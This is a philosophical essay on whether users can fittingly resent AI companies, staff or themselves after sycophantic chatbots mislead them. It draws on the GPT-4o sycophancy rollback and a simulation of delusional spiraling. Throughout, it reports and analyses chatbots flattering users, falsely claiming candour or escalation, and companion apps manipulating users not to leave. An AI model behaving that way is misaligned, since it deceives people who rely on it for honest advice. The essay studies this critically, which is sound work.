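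Nickel makes another argument against Goldberg's kind of view. When he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees do not make it fire, so he is not relying on them to do that and cannot be trusting them to do it. Similarly, the baker did not rely on anyone at the company to assess her plan. But she could have relied on the company to have built and tested an assistant that would not simply tell owners what they hoped to hear.

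In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes a relationship in which users trust a technology directly and its engineers indirectly. He suggests that we can tell whom people had been trusting by whom they blame after an accident. When the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed dozens of workers, the public lost confidence in the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, and in engineers generally. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, people seem to have distrusted companies and government bodies as well. Blame is useful but inconclusive evidence of earlier trust, because people may blame a firm they had never heard of until the accident.

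Nguyen's remark about Apple raises a more serious difficulty for Goldberg. Nguyen depends on Apple's manufacturing staff to make working laptops. If they failed, he might be furious but would not feel betrayed, because he thinks only people close to us can betray us. If he is right, the baker's complaint would express ordinary anger rather than a sense of betrayal if it were directed at the company.

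But the veteran in Kirton's example felt betrayed by rescuers he may never have met, because they belonged to his own side. A nurse could feel the same about a pension fund that had gambled away thirty years of her contributions. The baker's connection with an AI company is much weaker, so "betrayed" may be too strong a word for what she can fittingly feel toward it, unless the company gave her reason to depend on it.

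### What the companies have published

Two of the largest developers have published long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). When OpenAI greatly expanded the document in early 2025, it addressed flattery directly. The Decoder reported that the company wanted its models to act as a firm sounding board for users' ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

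Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers that placate people as dishonest. An online guide to the document, also called *Claude's Constitution*, lists being non-deceptive and non-manipulative among its standards. An assistant that met these standards would not have praised the baker's forecast or begged the woman to stay up.

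Anthropic and OpenAI present their standards mostly as aims. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* refers to the high standards of honesty "we want Claude to hold". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" toward which the company keeps adjusting its systems. OpenAI publishes the document to increase transparency and invite public discussion, according to its introduction, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* does mention the company's "commitments", but the ones it names are to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom.

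An aim is weaker than a promise. If a builder tells a couple that he aims to finish their kitchen by June and he finishes in August, he has not broken his word. But if he never ordered any cupboards, they can fairly say that he misled them. By announcing an aim, he committed himself to a serious effort, and probably also to telling them if he was going to miss it. A developer that publishes a standard against flattery has arguably made the same two commitments to anyone it expects to believe the standard.

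Anthropic makes the second of these explicit in *Claude's Constitution*, where it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals and says that it "will be open" about the gaps. That statement is much closer to a promise than the standards are. Anthropic has since published at least one such gap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgments, so the figures depend on its accuracy. If Claude flatters a user about her marriage, she has run into a failure that Anthropic had measured and reported, but she can still ask what the company did after it learned the figure.

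Anthropic's document is also unusual because its primary audience is Claude. Suppose a restaurant owner writes instructions for his waiters, including never to recommend the fish just because it needs using up. A diner who finds a copy in the car park learns how he wants his staff to behave, but he has not promised her anything. If he hangs the instructions by the door, she can reasonably expect the waiters to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their documents on the web, which is more like hanging them by the door. However, Anthropic says that it wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

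### Users who never read them

Few people read such documents before asking for advice about a café. That would matter on some theories of trust. Benjamin McMyler, for instance, thinks that to trust someone is to accept an assurance they have given you, and that in giving it they take on responsibility for what follows if you believe them. The baker had never seen the assurance, so she could not have accepted it.

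Nguyen thinks that trust does not need an assurance. He imagines crossing dangerous ground by stepping exactly where a stranger ahead of him steps, when the stranger does not know anyone is following. This is a kind of trust, but if the stranger led Nguyen into a bog, the stranger would not have betrayed him in any sense that called for an apology.

Hawley's account is more useful to the baker, because it allows a commitment to be implicit and does not require it to have been made to the person who trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother can trust her daughter's friend to keep a promise to drive the daughter home from a party, even though the friend made the mother no promise. Similarly, an airline that skips inspections betrays all its passengers, including those who have never read the maintenance schedule.

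A company that offers an assistant as a source of advice plausibly has an implicit commitment not to let it simply please people. Hawley thought, as Kirton notes, that we can avoid implicit commitments by warning people not to rely on us. But a line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes does not warn users that it is biased toward pleasing them. Similarly, a greengrocer's sign saying that his scales may be slightly inaccurate does not warn customers that the scales always err in his favour.

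It is less clear that the baker trusted the company, since she may never have thought about it, but she could have trusted it without noticing. Baier compared trust to air, which we notice only when it becomes scarce or polluted. If the baker would have been shocked to learn that the company knew about the flattery and had done nothing, she was probably trusting it to act. If she would have shrugged it off as what companies are like, she was only relying on its product, and the company could wrong her without betraying her.

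Companion apps invite much closer trust than this. A company that advertises its app as a friend who will always be there has little ground to complain when a customer believes the advertisement. If the company then uses her attachment to keep her from going to bed, "betrayal" seems a much more natural word than it does in the case of the business plan.

### "I'm being honest with you"

Suppose the baker had asked the assistant to be honest because she could take it, and it had replied, "I'm being honest with you. This plan is exceptional." The first sentence is no evidence of honesty, since a flatterer would say the same. But a friend who tells you he is being honest also makes himself answerable to you if he is not, and on McMyler's view, you accept this when you trust him.

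The assistant can put an assurance into words, but it may not be able to make itself answerable for it. A seven-year-old can sign a mortgage, but the signature creates no debt. If the assistant cannot recognise that the baker has a claim on it, its assurance likewise creates no obligation.

The company might be giving the assurance instead. A recorded message about how much a company values its callers is the company's own statement, because somebody there approved it. Nobody approved the sentence about honesty. But suppose a museum installs an automatic guide that composes its own answers, and the guide gives a visitor the wrong closing time. If she complained, it would be a poor reply to say that no member of staff had told her that time, because the museum put the guide there to answer visitors' questions and wanted them to believe the answers.

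This does not mean that the company vouches for everything its assistant generates, such as every forecast the assistant calls realistic. But "I'm being honest with you" is a claim about how the assistant works, and the company is in a far better position than the baker to know whether it is true. If the company's own tests show that the assistant often flatters people while claiming to be candid, and the company lets the claims continue, it seems responsible for them.

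The case is even clearer for what ChatGPT told Brooks about escalating their conversation for review. ChatGPT was describing what would happen inside OpenAI, in OpenAI's own product, and Brooks could not easily have checked it. Although no employee lied to him, he had as much reason to treat the statement as the company's as the visitor had with the closing time.

The companion's "I need you!" is different, because an app might produce it as part of a role. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on Anthropic's document, describes an exception to the duty of honesty for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", in which someone is explicitly playing devil's advocate or another character. An actor who says "I need you" on stage has not assured anyone of anything. If the woman had been enjoying a story with the app, its declarations of love would have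 been no more dishonest than the actor's.

But she had stopped playing and meant it when she typed that she was going to bed. The app tried to keep her from going by appealing to the character's supposed need. An actor who followed an audience member to the bus stop and begged her not to leave could not excuse himself by saying he was still in character.

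## Whether resentment fits the company, its staff, other users or oneself

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and began a leak that lasted five months. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans, where he lived, was angry, but people struggled to find a target for their anger. Many boycotted BP's petrol stations, but BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott hurt small independent owners.

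The baker could have the same difficulty with the company that made her assistant. She might be sure the company had treated her carelessly and still wonder whether she can resent a company at all, or only somebody who works there.

### Whether a company can disregard anyone

When people say that a company doesn't care about its customers, they may only mean that its managers don't. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) describes a case where criticism of the company is harder to read as criticism of individuals. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in March 1987, and nearly two hundred people drowned. An official inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" throughout the company that ran the ferry. But the courts failed to identify anyone in the company or on the ship who was seriously enough at fault, and nobody received a penalty that seemed to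 match the deaths.

Pettit and Christian List have also shown how a group can make a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a firm's policy is to release an update if it passes the technical tests, trial users like it, and the staff who have tried it have no serious worries. Ana thinks the update failed the tests, Ben thinks users disliked it, and Carla thinks the staff's worries are serious, but each accepts that it meets the other two conditions. All three therefore oppose the release. But each condition has two votes out of three, so the firm will release the update if it takes a majority vote on each condition and then applies its policy.

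The three could vote on the release directly, but then the firm would be committed to the view that the update met every condition for release but should not go out. According to Shoemaker's summary, Pettit thinks that groups with a mission and a reputation are under great pressure to avoid such contradictions. They let their answers to the separate questions settle the outcome, and the resulting judgement is the group's own.

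Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, make a similar point with an imaginary manufacturer, Acme, which aims to profit from industrial chemicals and, less firmly, to protect the environment. Acme's directors may care a great deal about the environment themselves, but in the boardroom they reason from Acme's priorities and may vote to give up a cleaner process if it turns out to be ruinously expensive. Björnsson and Hess think these priorities guide Acme much as beliefs and intentions guide a person, so its actions can express "straightforward analogs to good or ill will".

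An AI company could have priorities of this kind. If it ranks growth in weekly users above candour, an engineer who would never flatter a friend may spend her working days making an assistant more agreeable. One might object that a company is only a puppet, because people control everything it does. Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's decisions also depend on events inside her that are not themselves decisions. We still hold her responsible, as long as her own commitments reliably shape those events. LeBar (2019) notes that they accept the burden of showing that the company itself, and not merely the people in it, has the capacities of a moral agent.

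Tollefsen (2003), in *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, argues, without first asking what sort of thing a group is, that Strawson's framework of reactive attitudes extends to groups and justifies holding them responsible, as Strawson thought it did for individuals. But people also get angry at self-checkouts, so the habit of resenting companies needs some support from facts about what companies can do. Björnsson and Hess's account of how Acme makes decisions would provide that support.

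The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes two individualist objections to the idea that groups can be responsible. Some individualists deny that a group can be a moral agent apart from its members, and others think that collective responsibility is unfair to individuals. The unfairness objection is a good reason not to be rude to a company's cleaners, but a weaker reason not to resent the company, because someone can resent a company for its priorities without thinking that everyone who works there chose them.

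### What a company cannot feel

Shoemaker accepts that companies can be blameworthy in one sense, because they can decide badly and can explain their decisions. But he denies that they are fitting targets of angry blame, which includes resentment. His argument begins with what would make such anger go away. If a friend promises to help you move house and doesn't turn up, you may forgive him if he later apologises, pays for the van and swears never to do it again. But if you found out that he was only pretending to be sorry, you would probably take your forgiveness back. Shoemaker concludes that you wanted remorse all along, in which your friend painfully sees what he did from your point of view.

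A company can apologise, pay and change its policies, but it cannot feel remorse. Björnsson objected to Shoemaker that it might be enough if BP had written to its critics showing that it understood their outrage, brought in independent experts to investigate, and held regular meetings to consider what it could have done differently. Shoemaker replies that a critic could still wonder whether BP was sincere, and that no further fact would settle it. In terms of his three kinds of responsibility, companies are answerable but not accountable. Resentment therefore does not fit them, but disapproval and protest do, since protest only demands that they act differently.

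The baker could write an angry review demanding that the company test its assistant for flattery, and on either view the company would be a suitable target. The views differ about what follows if the company then does everything she asks. Björnsson and Hess could say that it had expressed something close enough to guilt to satisfy her resentment. On Shoemaker's view, her protest has succeeded, but no company can feel bad about her savings. If she still wants that, she can want it from the managers, who are capable of remorse.

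Shoemaker's argument shows that people who resent a company cannot get the remorse they want from it. It shows less clearly that their resentment is mistaken. The woman who resents her dead father will get no remorse from him either, and her resentment can still be accurate. But Shoemaker also thinks that regard for other people requires the ability to feel what their lives are like for them. If that is right, a company as such can neither have nor lack the kind of regard that resentment is about.

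Semler and Madva have the same disagreement about feeling over AI systems, and users should settle it the same way in both cases. Someone who excuses the chatbot because it feels nothing needs some other difference between the two to justify resenting the company itself, rather than its staff. One difference is that companies employ people who know what it means to lose £40,000, and can write that knowledge into policies that stop a product from going on sale. So a company can clearly take customers' interests into account, whereas the baker had no evidence that her assistant could. Her resentment can fit the company if regard does not require feeling, and even if it does, her resentment can fit the people who made the company's decisions, provided they knew enough.

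Shoemaker narrows the gap further by conceding that a company might bind itself to a response that a wrong would trigger automatically and that would burden it heavily, as remorse burdens a person. An AI company could, for example, commit to compensating everyone whom its assistant had flattered about a serious financial decision, whatever the effect on its profits. Shoemaker thinks that such arrangements might make companies accountable to some degree, but that no company has gone nearly far enough.

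### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company published two explanations, so we can examine what a real company knew and did. Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality (Willison, 2025).

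OpenAI's second and longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several things the company rewards when it trains an update, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each of these "reward signals" shapes how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

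Before release, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small number of ChatGPT users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who test each model by chatting with it said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

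OpenAI released the update because the numbers were encouraging, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company wrote that the update had flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

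In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on OpenAI's forum was dissatisfied with the first explanation of the update, which was that it was an attempt to improve the model's personality. "That's manipulation," the user wrote, and complained that there was no accountability. If OpenAI has an excuse, though, this anger is at least partly mistaken.

### What the company could plead

Ignorance is the most obvious excuse. OpenAI says it did not catch the problem before launch, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone had seen a measurement of the flattery and released the update anyway. But people can be ignorant because they didn't bother to find out. A chef who serves undercooked chicken may truthfully say he did not know it was pink inside, but his customers could still resent him if he had often talked about the danger and never bought a thermometer.

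OpenAI was in a somewhat better position than the chef. It had a large set of checks, and the testers' warning was vague. It was also still learning how people used ChatGPT, and it says they had come to ask for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. But the company had discussed this particular risk, was adding a signal that rewarded the model for pleasing people, and had no test for whether the model pleased them too much. Its ignorance therefore makes it less at fault, but still partly at fault.

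The company could also plead good intentions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. There is no reason to doubt that its staff wanted people to like the product. But someone can want to please people and still care too little about whether they are well served, like a grandfather who gives a diabetic child sweets because he loves to see her smile.

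OpenAI's speed in withdrawing the update is better evidence of good will than its stated intention. It withdrew the update within four days, even though its own trial users had liked it. Someone who knew this would have little reason to keep believing that the company was content for its model to flatter people in that way. Mild resentment at its carelessness would fit the episode, but contempt probably would not. This judgment depends on OpenAI's own account, and companies choose what to include in such accounts.

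It is harder for a company to claim good intentions when its app manipulates users who say goodbye. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, the wellness app Flourish never produced a manipulative farewell, so a companion app can evidently be built to let people leave. Even if nobody wrote or chose the other apps' pleas to stay, a company that makes money when people stay, and has never checked how its app responds when they try to leave, has weak grounds for saying it meant well.

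The remaining excuse a company might give is that it only gave users what they wanted, since people liked the update in the trial and generally rate flattering answers highly. But most people who enjoy an opinion of their work believe it is honest. Diners who praise a restaurant's "wild salmon" are not asking for farmed salmon with a false label. OpenAI did not use this excuse, and wrote that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

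The excuse is stronger when people know that the chatbot is flattering them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One participant thought that the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". A company owes no apology to someone who knowingly enjoys its chatbot's flattery. But the excuse does not apply to the baker, because she asked whether her plan was sound.

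### Why the date of the flattery matters

Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as evidence accumulates. Suppose the baker had shown an assistant her plan in January 2023. Perez and colleagues had only just documented sycophancy in language models, and Sharma and colleagues' study of its link with human ratings had not yet appeared. A developer at that time might reasonably have thought flattery was a minor quirk, or not thought about it at all. If so, the baker's resentment would probably be mistaken, however large her loss.

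OpenAI could no longer use that defence by the start of May 2025, because it had described in its own posts how user feedback could push a model toward flattery. Its competitors could not really use it either, since they could read the same posts. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi on 6 May, four days after OpenAI published its longer explanation. By then, according to the company, it had restored the previous version. Brooks was therefore presumably not using the withdrawn update during the three weeks in which the chatbot told him he had made a great discovery. OpenAI had removed an especially sycophantic version, but it had also just announced that its pre-release checks did not yet test for sycophancy. Brooks therefore has a better claim to resent the company than someone whom the update flattered on 25 April.

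More evidence followed in June 2025, when *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was living in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues cite reports from later that year that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 broadly similar cases, and that serious cases had been linked to at least 14 deaths. Even if some of these people would have fallen ill without a chatbot, companies had been warned. A developer whose assistant praises a hopeless business plan in the autumn of 2026 therefore cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

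A company may know that its assistant flatters users without knowing how to stop it. It might test every update for flattery, hold back the worst ones, publish its error rates and still let the baker down. It could then say that it had taken reasonable care, and that excuse can hold however much evidence there is that flattery is harmful. But the standard of reasonable care rises as tests get better and people entrust assistants with more.

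Later knowledge does not make earlier resentment fitting either. The baker of January 2023 may feel angrier after reading about Torres and Brooks, but the company did not know about them when its assistant answered her. She could fittingly resent the company for what it did next, such as continuing to sell the model unchanged after learning how it had affected people. That would be a different complaint, which users whom the assistant never flattered might share.

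### Engineers, executives and raters

Shoemaker notes that people find it easier to be angry with a company's executives or press officers than with the company, because those are human beings with a full range of reactions. It is also easier to be unfair to them, because an executive's fault depends on what he knew and decided, and a user who sees only a chat window usually doesn't know who made the decisions.

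In OpenAI's account, the engineers who worked on the separate changes have a fairly good excuse, because each change looked beneficial by itself and the trouble seems to have come from the combination. An engineer who added the thumbs signal might have been expected to see the danger, but perhaps also to trust that the main reward signal would keep it in check. The testers who reported that something felt off did roughly what a user would want, so the baker has more reason to thank them than to resent them.

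The people who chose to release the update and those who had decided which checks could stop a release are better candidates for resentment. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout and name none of them. The baker could still resent whoever was responsible, just as a man who finds a key scratch down his car can resent whoever did it. He would be wrong only if a branch had fallen on the car. Similarly, her resentment of some unknown executive would be mistaken if everyone who had a say had acted reasonably on what they knew.

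In that situation, the company might still have been careless, as the ferry company was. Perhaps every team assumed that another was testing for flattery. But somebody is usually in charge of preventing such mistakes, so the complexity of the organisation is not enough to show that no individual was at fault.

Raters and other users also helped to produce the flattery, because their approval went into the training, but most of them are poor targets for resentment. A student who clicks the thumbs-up under kind words about her essay has no duty to protect a retired man's feelings about his elegy, and no way of knowing that her click might affect them. A paid rater who was told to check answers for accuracy, but always picked the friendlier one so that he could finish early, was careless and might have realised that strangers would depend on his work. Even so, any resentment of him should be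 faint, because his was one judgement among many thousands and the company decided what to do with them all.

Resenting other users for liking flattery has another problem in the retired man's case, because he was happy with the praise for a week and may well have clicked the thumbs-up himself.

### Nobody responsible, or too many people

If the engineers and the raters each have an excuse and the assistant is exempt, it can seem that nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, quote Andreas Matthias's original formulation, that some machines' actions fall into the gap because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff have made similar arguments about autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that such a weapon is too autonomous for its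 developers and commanders to be held responsible for what it does, but not autonomous enough to be held responsible itself.

Matthias's argument is more convincing for a single flattering answer than for a tendency to flatter. Someone can be responsible for a tendency without being able to predict each instance of it, as with the half-trained dog in the playground. Developers also have a good deal of control over this tendency, since they can measure how often a model flatters people, and OpenAI took about a day to replace one that flattered them too much.

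Oimann and Tollon sort the replies to Matthias into three kinds. Some philosophers argue that people do meet the usual conditions for responsibility, as the dog's owner does. Others accept that sometimes nobody is responsible but see nothing strange in that, because those cases are accidents. A third group would change the conditions so that somebody qualifies. For resentment, the first two replies seem enough. If a company had taken every reasonable precaution and its assistant flattered the baker through some fluke, she would have lost her savings without anyone having disregarded her. That would be hard to accept, but it would not reveal a flaw in our idea of responsibility, just as a storm sinking a well-run ferry would not. Loosening the conditions to give her somebody to resent would only direct her resentment at someone who had not disregarded her.

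Oimann and Tollon also think the dispute repeats an older one, over whether people are responsible because of their control and knowledge or because of how others respond to them. They find that the philosophers who believe in a gap all start from control and knowledge. But as the example of the dog suggests, one can start there and still deny the gap if the people involved had enough of both.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents may demand that the driver tell them what happened and how he had tried to drive safely, and he would be callous to say that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener calls being answerable in this way strict moral answerability. A person has it if they caused a harm and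 had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they were at fault.

Many people can meet both conditions in the same case. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, Kiener's candidates include the software engineers, the quality testers, the officials who checked that it followed the rules, the designers of the warning display, and the person at the wheel. The baker's list might include the people who chose the reward signals, those who ran the trials, and those who decided how confident the assistant should sound. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many candidates in practice. For example, the baker might write to each team and be referred to the next.

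Matthias and Kiener disagree less than they appear to, at least about resentment. The lorry driver owes the parents an explanation, but they would be mistaken to resent him, because he took all the care he could. Similarly, a dozen people could owe the baker an explanation without any of them deserving her resentment. She would have an abundance of people to ask and, in a harmless sense, a gap, because none of them would be to blame.

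The response to such a request can also create new grounds for resentment. If the lorry driver shrugs and tells the parents that these things happen, he shows a disregard that he had not shown on the road. Similarly, a company that had been careful before the baker lost her money would show a new disregard if it then told her that users accept all risks when they click "agree".

The baker does not have to choose one target. The mock jurors had to divide the fault into shares that added up to 100%, but resentment does not have to be divided this way. If two brothers both forget to visit their mother in hospital, the fact that both forgot does not halve the resentment each deserves.

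### When self-reproach fits

The user is also a possible target of resentment. The baker typed the question, believed the answer and spent the money. Self-reproach is a natural reaction, but it combines several feelings, and each is fitting under different conditions.

Regret, which Shoemaker links to how well someone weighs reasons, fits if the baker's decision was poor given what she could have known at the time. It probably was in one respect, since she could have stood on the pavement and seen that the shop next door got eighty customers a day. Guilt would fit only if she had shown someone too little regard, for instance by not telling her husband about the lease when half of the savings were his.

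Both feelings are compatible with resenting the company. Someone who leaves the back door unlocked can blame himself and still resent the burglar. This suggests that a company doesn't adequately answer complaints by saying that users ought to check what its assistant tells them. They ought to, but the company invites people to rely on the assistant precisely because checking is slow and expensive.

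Enjoying the praise is not in itself a reason for self-reproach. The retired man was happy because he thought a fairly well-read critic admired his elegy, and most people would be happy about that. But if he had suspected after a day that the praise was empty and had put off testing it because he liked the feeling, he would have reason to be embarrassed about how he handled his doubts as well as about having believed the praise.

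What he asked for matters more. If he had typed "Say something lovely about my poem, I've had a rotten day", it would be unreasonable to resent anyone for the praise he got. If he had asked the assistant to be gentle but to tell him whether the poem was any good, he would have given it permission to word its verdict kindly, but not to make one up. Requests often fall between these two. A man who writes "I think this is the best thing I've ever done, what do you think?" is hoping for a compliment, but he has also asked a question. Human friends manage to respond to both, so his hope does not excuse a false answer, though it may make him a little less surprised to get one.

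The woman in the goodbye example asked for nothing. She may be embarrassed that she apologised to an app for half an hour, but she has little reason to blame herself for feeling guilty, since that kind of plea produces guilt in considerate people.

### A perfect reasoner who goes wrong

People who have come through a delusion often feel stupid, as if they must have reasoned badly. Chandra and colleagues tested this assumption with a mathematical model. They simulated conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly, and counted how often the user became almost certain of something false.

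Their model concerns any question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. For the baker, the question is whether her plan is sound, and it is not. She starts with no view either way. In each round she voices an opinion with a probability equal to her current confidence in it, so if she is 70% sure the plan is sound, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts. Because the plan is unsound, each fact has a 40% chance of seeming to favour it. If the plan were sound, the chance would be 60%. The chatbot tells her one of the two facts, and she revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

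A favourable fact is 1.5 times as likely if the plan is sound as if it is unsound. If she trusts the chatbot to pick facts at random and report them truthfully, each favourable fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. After twelve more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, her odds are about 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure the plan is sound. Chandra and colleagues treat 99% certainty of the false answer as a catastrophe, because at that point a person might act on it. The arithmetic implies that an impartial chatbot would produce such false certainty in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations.

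A sycophantic chatbot instead reports whatever will most support the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. As she grows more confident that the plan is sound, she says so more often, and the chatbot supplies more reasons to believe it. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. The rate of catastrophe was already clearly above the impartial chatbot's when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was.

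They then tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from making anything up. This helped, but the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. When the baker says that her plan is sound, a truthful sycophant needs only one of its two facts to be favourable, and the chance of that is 64%, even though only 40% of the facts are. The second remedy was to make her aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she tried to judge its bias as well as her plan. This lowered the rate of catastrophe a good deal and made a chatbot that flattered her in most replies easier to catch, but moderate flattery still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did. Combining the remedies again reduced the risk but did not remove it. For a user who knew about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that invented facts, probably because its bias was harder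 to detect.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that delusions of this kind are not a sign of lazy or irrational thinking. Their result weakens one reason for users to blame themselves, because a user can weigh everything she was told correctly and still end up certain of something false. It also weakens a company's excuse that it warned its users, since even a user who fully understood the chatbot's strategy remained at some risk.

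The model supports weaker conclusions about real people. Chandra and colleagues chose its numbers as plausible values, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on them. They describe an ideal reasoner as the most robust user one could hope for, but theirs hears only from the chatbot, a handicap most people don't have. She cannot count the customers next door, show her plan to an accountant or stop chatting. A person of ordinary intelligence who did any of these things might fare better.

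So the baker's regret fits if it is about where she looked for evidence, but much less if it is about how she reasoned from what the assistant told her. The same distinction supports a milder judgment of Brooks than his own fear that something was wrong with his mind. He came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but carried on, as a well-informed user in the simulations sometimes does. He can reasonably regret that for three weeks he put most of his doubts to the program he doubted. He finally described his theory to Gemini, an outside check that the simulated user cannot make.

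## Whether the user was wronged or only harmed

The baker may regret that she never counted the customers next door and still have a complaint against the company that made her assistant. She has a complaint only if the company owed her something. A rival who opened across the street and sold better bread might cost her as much as the false praise did, but would harm her without wronging her, because the rival never owed her its customers.

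### Duties owed to a particular person

If you promise to help Stephanie move house and then stay in bed, you do wrong, and you also wrong Stephanie. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (Jonker 2020) uses a promise like this to introduce directed duties, which are owed to somebody. Stephanie's neighbours may think badly of you, but you did not owe it to them to help her. Not all directed duties come from promises. Jonker points out that burning down Stephanie's house would wrong her even if she were a stranger.

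*What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), by Michael Thompson, made this distinction central to later discussions. It contrasts judgements about one agent, such as "she did wrong", with judgements that relate two agents, such as "she wronged him". Thompson finds the same contrast in the law. A criminal verdict of guilty describes only the defendant, and a criminal law can protect rare birds or old buildings just as it protects people. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff complains that the defendant has wronged her, and if she wins, the defendant owes her a remedy.

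Someone can therefore act wrongly without wronging anybody. Thompson imagines lying to someone who pries into something that is none of his business. The liar may be right to feel ashamed, but the prying person has no complaint. So proving that AI flattery is dishonest would not show that it wrongs the people it flatters. The baker has a stronger claim to have been wronged than the prying person, because she asked a question that her assistant was there to answer.

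It is harder to say what makes a duty owed to someone. Joseph Raz thought that a person has a right when her interests are a sufficient reason to hold somebody else to a duty. H. L. A. Hart emphasised her power to release the other person from that duty. Thompson suspects that both ideas assume the relation they are meant to explain, and Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, agrees that the grounds remain obscure. *Rights and Demands* (2025), a reply to Frances Kamm, offers a more practical test, on which my duty to you to do something is equivalent to your standing to demand that I do it. For example, Stephanie can demand that you get out of bed, whereas her neighbours can only say that you ought to.

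### Placing the three cases

The rival's bread harms the baker without wronging her, and people can also wrong somebody without harming her. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary, puts it back and never mentions it may leave her no worse off, but he still wrongs her because she has a claim to privacy.

The table shows where the business plan, the poem and the goodbye fall, along with two variations. The left-hand column is based on the assumption that the makers knew or should have known how their products behaved and did not take reasonable care to prevent it.

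| | The maker wronged the user | The maker did not wrong the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The user ended up worse off** | The business plan; the goodbye | The business plan in January 2023, if its maker had no good reason to expect flattery |
| **The user did not end up worse off** | The poem | A poem whose author had asked only for "something lovely" |

In the business plan case, the baker is £40,000 poorer, but the praise harmed her only if she would have done better without it. If she had already signed the lease and would have opened the café whatever the assistant told her, the praise did not cause the loss. Her case would then move to the bottom row but stay in the same column, because the company would have been just as careless about people in her position.

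The poem is in the bottom row because the retired man lost nothing, but flattery can do damage that isn't financial. Eisikovits and Turner wrote about the subject in the journal *AI and Ethics*, and then for general readers in *AI chatbots prioritizing flattery over facts is risky* (2026). Turner argues that sycophancy causes both moral and epistemic harms, according to an announcement of his talk by Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*.

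An epistemic harm is damage to what someone believes or to their ability to find things out. The retired man believed something false about his poem for a week. He may also have left a weak fourth line alone because he thought the poem was finished, and he may not believe his daughter when she sincerely praises his next one. The last of these seems the most serious, since it spoils praise he could otherwise have trusted. Moral harm could include damage to how people treat one another, such as the reluctance to make amends that Cheng and colleagues found. The retired man does not seem to have been harmed in this way, since he was not quarrelling with anyone.

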